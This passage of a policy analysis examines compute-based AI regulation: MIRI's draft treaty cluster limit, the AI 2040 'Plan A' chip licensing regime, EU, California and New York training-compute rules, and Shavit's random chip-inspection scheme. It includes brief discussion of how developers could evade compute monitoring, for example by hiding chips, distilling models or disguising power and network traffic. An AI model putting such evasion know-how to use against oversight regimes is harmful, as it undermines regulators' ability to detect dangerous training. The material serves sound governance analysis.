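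The limit on clusters exists to make the limits on training enforceable. The coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Any collection above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. They would first check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones, which the agreement generally allows. For medium-sized training, they would also check that the developer used approved methods.

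Anyone with more than 16 H100s would therefore have to do much more than register. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the threshold is two full servers. A university group with three servers could keep them only in a facility that inspectors monitored, and would have to move them if its own machine room did not qualify.

A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the same figure. Its *Article V Chip Consolidation* expects inspectors to locate large data centres within days or weeks, though moving the chips into approved sites could take longer because some sites would have to be built first. Buying chips would still be fairly easy, since *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* gives sales within member countries a presumption of approval. The reasoning is that chips wear out or become obsolete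 within a few years, while a chip factory keeps producing for much longer.

The book itself suggests a possible line of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. This refers to data-centre chips such as the H100, at about $30,000 each, though readers sometimes take it to mean gaming cards. The phrase is still imprecise, because Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is more than twice as fast as an H100, so eight of them would exceed the treaty's line, which is the equivalent of 16 H100s.

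One published objection is that the agreement's threshold of 16 H100s is too low. The largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need 1,981 years to do that much work. By this argument, since those runs have not caused a catastrophe, the agreement could allow much larger private clusters without allowing anything more dangerous than what already exists.

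The arithmetic is right, and the point is strong for now. Scher and colleagues' answer has to rest on future progress, and their paper contains most of that answer. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, seven years of progress would reduce the 1,981 years to less than one, and the agreement is supposed to last for decades. The margin is also smaller at the lower thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at 30% of peak speed would reach the monitored level of 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days and the forbidden level of 10^24 in a little under seven years.

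Because of this factor of three, the coalition would have to divide the cluster threshold by three every year to keep the same level of protection, from 16 H100s to about 5, then to fewer than 2, and in the third year to less than one. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would certainly be undesirable and might be impossible. They therefore propose restricting research to stop the algorithms from improving.

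That weakens their case for setting the line at 16 specifically. If the research restrictions work, algorithms will not improve and the objector's figure of 1,981 years will stay about right, so a line of several hundred H100s might be safe enough. If the restrictions fail, a line of 16 will not be safe for long either. The low line makes most sense as a precaution in case the restrictions slow research without stopping it. It also makes it harder to assemble a large operation from many small sites, though Rahman, who also works at MIRI, found that developers could still evade a line based on speed alone, and proposed adding a second line based on the chips' memory.

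For people outside large institutions, the research restrictions could matter more than the registry. The restricted research in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* includes methods for decentralised training and any training method "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Many hobbyists and volunteer projects try to make models train on cheap machines. Someone with one gaming card would have nothing to register but could still break the treaty by developing a better way to train models on it. Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for safe applications such as self-driving cars, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Those people presumably include some of the future researchers that critics worry about.

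Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever first controls a superintelligence could hold more power than any government has had. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is close, but others will see a large and certain drawback in exchange for a speculative benefit. Choosing between 16 chips and 1,600 will not settle that disagreement.

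### Plan A: AI chips in inspected buildings

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments keep AI development going under joint control. *AI 2040* calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

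The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, sets out the chip rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, they work as follows:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and submit to inspections.
- Buyers register too and accept inspections, and they need further permission before they resell a chip.
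- Data centres register, and must show inspectors that they are well protected against cyber-attack.
- A data centre that trains AI publishes basic facts, including the size of its training runs, and must be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. Cruder kill switches would serve until that is ready.

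Plan A goes well beyond a duty to declare. Requiring permission to resell is licensing, and the halt mechanism is a kill switch in the plain sense of the word. Nvidia's slogan therefore applies to Plan A, though it largely doesn't apply to the Chip Security Act.

Registration is meant to let two governments that distrust each other keep an agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each government would send auditors to the other's licensed data centres, known as "whitesites". New chips would go there straight from the factory. Officials would trace existing chips through customer records and the power demand of large sites, then move them there too. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

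If a country had 10 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would let it hide 150,000, which is more than the cluster threshold in Biden's order. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with this share would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and Plan A aims to finish its work before then. A mostly favourable review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, finds the guesses behind that calculation plausible but uncertain. If a covert project needed far less computing power than assumed, 98.5% coverage would not be enough, and governments would have a reason to look for smaller and smaller collections of chips.

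Astral Codex Ten's account draws the line by type of chip and gives no minimum number. Its example of a covered chip is the H100, at $40,000, and it says that no device costing less than that contains a covered chip, so laptops and phones would need no licence. But the Ohio hobbyist's second-hand H100 would be covered. Read literally, the rules would require the reseller to get permission and the hobbyist to register, and would then send the chip to an inspected data centre. A plan that tolerates 1.5% of chips going missing could surely tolerate a few thousand in private homes, so an exemption would do it little harm. Without one, Plan A is stricter for this buyer than Scher and colleagues' agreement, which leaves a single H100 alone.

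The plan could later extend to consumer hardware. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which would be too big a project to keep secret. If production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its present level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates that point would come in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sped up the economy. Laptop owners would pay a tax or buy a slightly different laptop, but would still have no paperwork to file. Hobbyists who train models at home would lose more, because they could not do so on the redesigned chips.

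Unlike the proposal by Scher and colleagues, Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, on the theory that open research removes the incentive to race and lets many countries keep up. This makes it much easier for outsiders to learn how the best systems work. But a published algorithm might some day make modest hardware dangerous, which is the risk Scher and colleagues want to prevent. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that the deal would become impossible once academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, and gives this as a reason to finish within a few decades.

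Open-weight models would fare worse under the plan, which would stop companies from training new ones after 2030, although nobody would search private computers for old ones. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real drawback, and suggests that companies might by then have stopped giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train. In a reply to critics, one of the plan's authors wrote that it would still work without the ban. If so, the plan's supporters could drop the ban, which open contributors have more reason to oppose than any other part.

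Astral Codex Ten guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price per unit of computing falls by about 30% a year. It also guesses that chip making would move from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying its regulation is. These are rough personal estimates, as the blog admits. Its own first guess was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, and a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th.

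Astral Codex Ten compares the rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply still costs $14 and nobody thinks the country has become a dictatorship as a result. The comparison is a good reply to people who call chip registration a global panopticon, but a poor one to people who worry about friction, because the blog also says that doctors and patients find the system extremely burdensome, with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. Manufacturers cope, and much of the trouble falls on individuals. If chip rules followed the same pattern, a student looking for one used H100 would give up, while Google would hire a compliance department.

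Astral Codex Ten also points out that hardly anybody complained when the US government imposed customer checks and third-party chip testing in January 2026. But those conditions apply to sales to China, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of how Americans would react to registering their own purchases.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, raises a more serious objection: once officials had access to the buildings, the monitoring equipment would let governments read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan promises that some services would keep no record of users' requests. By the critique's account, the full promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would run with no such promise, and nothing binds either government to honour the promise. The plan's author replied that surveillance would probably be worse without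 a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the best systems, and that the plan could work if the promise covered much more computing power.

The critique is right that registering data centers differs from monitoring the traffic on their internal cables. Biden's order required disclosure only of a cluster's location and computing power, and a government could adopt that requirement without any of the monitoring.

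Plan A also shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. In its scenario for 2032, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is nearly 15 each, just below the threshold Scher and colleagues set for a monitored facility.

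## Registering large training runs

Some rules about large training runs are already law, while general chip registries remain proposals. The European Union's rules have applied since August 2025, and California's since January 2026.

### Estimating a run before it starts

A developer who has to report a run in advance needs to know how large it will be. For a language model, the rule of thumb introduced earlier is usually enough:

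training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers while planning the run, so the estimate is available before training starts.

Another method starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as:

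training FLOP = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak perform 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, finish the 7-billion-parameter model in about five months, and reach 10^24 FLOP in about five years. A forecast can be wrong partly because the developer has to guess U in advance.

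The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that gives a range from about 5.9 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which includes the 10^23 threshold at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Increasing the training data from 2 trillion to 2.4 trillion tokens would put the central estimate above the threshold as well.

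Model size is a poor guide to whether a training run crosses the compute threshold. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model with only 600 million parameters, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The developer also has to know which computation to count. For the EU's higher threshold, the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data that the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a large "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, whereas Total Processing Performance gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

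### What the laws require

The table covers the main duties in the EU, California and New York as they stand in late 2026. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Who must produce what | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies the European Commission of its FLOP estimate and method | Within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that the model will reach it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
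| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | The provider keeps technical documents, informs companies that build on the model, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data | From the model's release on the EU market | The same |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer publishes a transparency report; a large developer also publishes a safety framework | The report is due when a new model is released | $1 million per violation |
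| New York's RAISE Act, developer registration | California's thresholds for a large developer | The developer files a statement identifying itself and its owners | Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, then at least every two years | $1,000 per day for a missing or uncorrected statement |

**The EU's notification duty** comes closest to registering an individual run. A developer should estimate its training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notice may arrive before training starts. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track the compute it uses and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

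In the notice, the European Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. It doesn't ask for the training code or the location of the chips. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced and so should be exempt from the stricter duties, but it has to supply the evidence and must comply while the Commission decides.

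This is registration under the distinction drawn earlier, because the developer doesn't have to wait for permission to train. But the stricter duties go well beyond a declaration. A provider above the threshold has to test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. A developer may therefore be free to train a model but unable to sell it.

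The 10^23 FLOP indicator helps determine whether a finished model counts as general-purpose. It does not require notice that a training run has begun. A model above this level must also be able to generate language, or make images or video from text, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only plays chess, predicts the weather or sharpens photographs does not qualify. In exceptional cases, a more versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify.

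The European Commission's draft threshold was 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and it later raised this to 10^23. The Commission explains in a footnote that its examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained the models only for research, and that it considered them unrepresentative of what the law should cover. Supporters of registration can cite this as a case of a regulator raising a threshold tenfold after noticing that it would reach academics. Even at the higher threshold, the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that qualified and another 126 that might, according to The Stack.

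An individual can be a provider under the AI Act, even of a free model, but the law covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". In its guidelines, the Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and says the coordinator of a collaborative project will usually be the provider. A volunteer group above the compute threshold would have to work out whether its free release was commercial activity and whether one member was responsible for the paperwork. The Commission recommends assessing each case individually, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions authoritatively.

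**People who modify models** are mostly not covered by these rules. The Commission considers someone who fine-tunes another developer's model a provider only if the work takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that means training on roughly 6 trillion more. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original computation, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Apart from one small robotics model, the largest case they knew of took up to about 14%.

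The limit is stricter when the original model's training compute is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it. It is then a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, which sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would reach in about two months, and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A modifier who crosses the limit usually has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties that apply to such models.

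**The exemption for open-source models** removes only the duties to keep technical documents for the authorities, to inform companies that build on the model and, for developers outside the EU, to appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. Open-source models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

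A hobbyist who releases weights for "non-commercial use only" also loses the exemption, because the licence has to allow every user to use, change and redistribute the model. Charging businesses but not academics has the same effect, as does offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising.

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems. The changes did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had not requested technical standards for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Developers can follow a code of practice, but this doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard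 would.

**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same 10^26-operation threshold as Biden's executive order and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Every developer above the threshold must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The act does not require developers to notify the state when they start a training run.

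New York's RAISE Act requires companies to register themselves but not their training runs. Governor Hochul objected that the original bill lacked specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to revise it, and signed the revisions in March 2026. New York and California now have identical requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

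The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer to register its name, its offices, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, the main owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. The developer files with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office publishes a list of those who have filed and charges them for its running costs. The information required by the statute doesn't mention chips, FLOP or any particular model, although the office can ask for more.

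The section bars a company from developing a frontier model in New York without a current statement, but unlike a licensing rule, it does not let the office refuse one. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Being publicly known to be unregistered would probably matter more to such a company than the fine. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the department within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

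The revenue test exempts small participants that a FLOP threshold alone could cover. Under the final version of New York's bill, a volunteer project with no revenue would not have to register even if cheap hardware one day let it train with 10^26 FLOP. The original bill set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in training spending, as Mondaq reported before the revision. California's basic transparency report applies above 10^26 FLOP regardless of the developer's revenue.

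### Reporting by cloud companies

All these laws rely largely on developers to measure their own runs honestly. Cloud companies could provide an outside check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an argument by the researchers Egan and Heim that the US government should require these companies to run know-your-customer checks, much as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering.

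In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their real owners. The companies would also have had to tell the department, normally within 15 days, when they learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyber-attacks. The legal basis for the identity checks was an order President Trump issued in January 2021 to counter foreign hackers, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on AI training.

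The Commerce Department took comments until April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the direct legal basis for the AI reports, though the 2021 order remained in force. The department's rule of November 2026 revives part of the proposal and applies it to data centres abroad.

The 2024 proposal would have required reports only on the training of very large models, but its identity checks had no minimum size. A student in Nairobi who rented one GPU for an hour would have had to prove who they were. American customers would have been exempt from full verification, but the cloud company would still have needed a way to establish that they were American. A customer check without its own minimum size can therefore burden people whose computing use is far below any training threshold.

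### Shavit's scheme for checking declared runs

A cloud company's records show that a customer used 5,000 chips for a month, but not what the customer computed. If a government owns its chips, there is no cloud company to report its use of them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a four-step scheme for checking such owners, in which the chips keep records. Chinchilla is a language model trained by the AI company DeepMind.

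1. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes a chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The chip then calculates a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if any of the weights changed. The developer keeps the copy, and the inspector can later read the hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
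3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry. They check each serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer shows which declared run produced each hash, and both sides test whether the transcript would really have led to those weights. A hash that no declared run can explain is evidence of a hidden one.

The timing has to be random, because a developer who knew when the next record was due could load a harmless model just before it. It would also be very hard for the developer to invent a false history that produced exactly the same weights.

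The number of inspections depends on the chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip would expose a hidden run. This is the share of the owner's chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip made a record. For a month-long run, inspectors who want to catch it with probability *p* need about

log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips a month. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses 3,800 of them for a month, enough for a run of about 10^25 FLOP on Shavit's assumption of full speed. If each chip makes a record every ten days on average, about 95% of the participating chips will have made at least one. Then *q* is 0.038 × 0.95, or about 3.6%, and a 90% chance of detection takes a little over 60 inspections a month.

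Strictly, the guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold. A record from before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that the run crossed it, because the developer might have stopped training at that point.

Random inspection suits a threshold near the frontier but becomes impractical at low thresholds, because smaller runs are much harder to find. For the same owner, Shavit calculates that finding a run the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would take about 24,300 inspections a year. At 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, a month-long run could use only about four of the 100,000 chips, so on the same assumptions inspectors would have to examine nearly half of all the chips every month.

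Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could detect training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But inspections grow roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so 100 million chips would require about ten times as many inspectors.

The paper's design has open problems, some of them serious. Repeating an entire run to check a transcript would cost as much as the original run, and two runs with identical settings may give slightly different weights. Developers would not want to show inspectors their data. Many chips already sold in 2023 lacked the necessary security features.

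Shavit's scheme covers specialised data-centre chips and excludes personal hardware, including gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. Shavit calls policing people's use of their own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and would also like to exempt some data-centre chips for teaching and small research projects. The scheme would cover chips like the second-hand H100 in Ohio, but its owner could reasonably ask for that exemption.

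### Telling training from other work

The scheme requires a way to tell whether a chip is training a model. Training a model, running a finished one (inference) and simulating the climate can all use the same chips and consist largely of the same matrix arithmetic. Shavit concedes that there is no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and so would exempt some chips from keeping records. The scheme's guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

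Some signs of training are visible from outside. Training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inference also leaves the weights unchanged, so two records of them made a week apart would match. But large scientific simulations also need fast connections, and much of reinforcement learning, a common way to improve a model after its main training, looks like inference because it alternates between producing answers and updating the weights. A developer trying to hide a run could also change its pattern of power use or network traffic.

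Even an inspector who correctly recognised training would not know whether the rule applied. The Commission's weather model and its chatbot could each take 10^24 FLOP on identical machines, but only the chatbot would count as general-purpose. The Commission distinguishes them by what the finished model does, which can't be determined from electricity use.

A government could avoid having to classify workloads as training or something else by requiring registration of any large matrix workload. It could check compliance against billing records, since multiplying chips by hours gives a rough total of the compute used. But the rule would also cover much besides training, such as inference, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model would perform 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP per day and reach the EU's threshold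 of 10^25 FLOP in under 72 days.

With a low threshold, this rule would also affect many small institutions. Sixteen H100s running chemistry simulations for 18 days would perform about as much computation as a 10^22-FLOP training run, so the chemists would have to register or prove that they were not training a model. Limiting the rule to training would spare them, but the authority would then depend on customers' descriptions of their work, backed by penalties for lying. That seems better for open participation, but it is easier to evade, and anyone who considers a single hidden run catastrophic will find it hard to accept.

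### Whether FLOP still measure what matters

Training FLOP are useful to regulators only as a stand-in for what a model can do, and critics argue that the connection is weakening. According to Ansari's summary, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that training computation and risk have no stable relationship and that thresholds ignore what happens after training. A deployed model can take more time on each problem, write many answers and choose the best, or use outside tools. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with a hundred times as much (10^26) by using more computation on each question.

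Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. Better algorithms, which already made the fixed 16-chip threshold problematic, further weaken the connection between training computation and capability.

Developers might also stay below a threshold deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos, also summarised by Ansari, identify four ways to do it:

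- fine-tuning a smaller existing model
- reusing parts of other models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation on inference

The Commission's counting rules partly address reuse and expansion by requiring a developer who builds existing weights into a new model to include the computation that produced them. The rules don't address extra inference, and they don't count the computation that trained the parent of a distilled model. A developer may therefore report a modest total for a small distilled model that learned a good deal from a system far above the threshold.

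Heim and Koessler reply that critics expect too much of a threshold, which should serve as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of what each model can do would then determine the safety measures. They accept that FLOP are a crude measure of risk, but a regulator can obtain the figure before training begins and check it against a cloud company's records. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown before release. Training runs that use more computation also cost more, so a threshold places most of the burden on developers who can afford it.

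They also argue that, with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts computation to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Better algorithms change this, but gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute in comparison. That reason is weaker now. They wrote before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and developers of o1 and later reasoning models use reinforcement learning much more heavily. The Commission's decision to count later training as well looks sounder now, though it makes the total harder to calculate.

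The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Ansari also considers training thresholds a useful first screen but objects to relying on them alone. A FLOP threshold still works for finding the companies with the largest runs, which are the ones the notification rules are meant to find. It is much less reliable for showing that everything below it is safe. The AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP.

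The effect on small developers depends largely on how regulators respond to the models that a threshold misses. Regulators could supervise inference as well as training. Ansari finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of 20 possible methods, but most of the evidence comes from large providers, and the methods work less well when people run models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than reporting a training run would.

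Regulators could instead lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler recognise that reason for lowering it, but also give a reason to raise it. As computing becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold covers developers with fewer resources, who find the duties harder to meet. Heim and Koessler would also raise the threshold if models just above it turned out to pose little risk.

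## Who the thresholds would reach, now and later

As of 2026, no registration rule in force comes close to covering hobbyists. The strictest proposal, the international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, would not cover the owner of a gaming PC either. But today it would cover some university groups, and volunteer projects that have trained well-known language models. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better every year, so the thresholds could cover quite different people in the 2030s, depending on whether officials raise them, lower them or leave them unchanged.

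### Six participants

The table compares six kinds of participant with the thresholds described in earlier sections. It converts each machine to H100-equivalents using Total Processing Performance and assumes the machine trains one model for 100 days at 30% of its peak speed.

| Participant | Machine | H100-equivalents | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | One RTX 5090 | 0.4 | 1.1 × 10^21 | None |
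| Hobbyist with a home-built machine | Four RTX 5090s | 1.7 | 4.3 × 10^21 | None |
| Buyer of a retired server | Eight A100s | 2.5 | 6.5 × 10^21 | None |
| University lab | Two servers with 16 H100s in all | 16 | 4.1 × 10^22 | MIRI's monitored training (10^22) |
| Volunteer project | 96 A100s | 30 | 7.8 × 10^22 | MIRI's cluster line (16) and monitored training |
| Funded open-model developer | 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 2.6 × 10^24 | MIRI's cluster line and training ban (10^24); EU indicator for general-purpose models (10^23) |

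Nobody in the table reaches the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law and Biden's lapsed order. The gamer would need about 25,000 years to reach 10^26.

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000. Its Total Processing Performance is two-fifths of an H100's, but that score uses a chip's best result across number formats. In the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses, the card is closer to a fifth of an H100. Even at the higher figure, one card would take two and a half years to reach 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring would begin. The retired server would take about five months.

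Few hobbyists attempt anything that long. Most fine-tune a model that someone else trained. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6), or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 1/200 of the lowest threshold in the table.

The university lab's two servers hold 16 H100s, exactly MIRI's cluster limit, so the lab could keep them where they are but could not add another H100. Any training run that used both servers for more than about 24 days would need approval.

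Many academics fall below these thresholds because they can't afford enough compute to reach them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write that the need for costly computing has marginalised academics and smaller companies. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, describes academic researchers as priced out of training the largest models, and doubts that a national research cloud would change the trend much. So a high threshold places no burden on academics, partly because they have already lost access to work on that scale. A low threshold would affect the best-equipped groups first.

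If a university bought 300 H100s for the whole campus, its computing centre would answer to the inspectors under MIRI's agreement. A student who borrowed two of the chips for a week would not have to file anything, but would be working in a monitored facility. If the student's own run passed 10^22 FLOP, it would need approval regardless of who owned the machine.

The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. MIRI's cluster threshold is about a millionth of that, and Biden's was about 0.7%.

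### The volunteer projects

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online and wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. It has since become a non-profit institute. Its models make a good test, because their sizes and training data are public and the rule of thumb is enough to estimate the computation. For GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and about 400 billion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

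The next table does the same for two more of its early models and for three open models of 2025.

| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Under MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, 2021 | 6 billion | 400 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, 2022 | 20.6 billion | 472 billion | 5.8 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
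| Pythia-12B | EleutherAI, 2023 | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Comma v0.1 | EleutherAI and partners, 2025 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities, 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

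All four EleutherAI models fall in the monitored band. Each used less than a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold, and none reaches the EU's threshold of 10^23. All four would have counted under the 10^22 threshold in the European Commission's first draft, so raising it mattered for this kind of project.

GPT-J also shows that a project can fall below the cluster threshold in MIRI's agreement and still exceed the training threshold. Google lent the project some of its own AI chips, with a combined peak speed of roughly 14 to 16 H100s. That is just under the cluster threshold, so the chips could have stayed where they were, but the five-week training run would have needed approval. GPT-NeoX-20B would have exceeded both thresholds. EleutherAI trained it on 96 A100s, which equal about 30 H100s, and the training takes around 75 days at 30% of peak speed.

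The volunteers did not own the chips in either case. A cluster rule would have made the company that lent the chips responsible for the paperwork, while a training rule would have made the project responsible, or whichever member agreed to sign.

MIRI's agreement would forbid training OLMo 2 32B or Apertus, both 2025 models from funded non-profits, again from scratch. Both models are fully open, including their training data, and academics use models like these to study how training works. Apertus is also within a factor of two of the EU's notification threshold, so a somewhat larger successor would oblige a group of public universities to notify the Commission and take on duties written for frontier companies.

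Volunteers can also pool machines over the internet. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and says that even this run used proper AI chips in different places. If the frontier means the largest known runs, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the decentralised run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well inside MIRI's monitored band and five times the EU's indicator.

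### Gaming cards and desktops with a lot of memory

Applying these thresholds requires knowing which chips count. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines a covered cluster in Article II as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. "Networked cluster" is the looser term because it may mean any chips in one place, so the definition, read literally, could include gaming cards.

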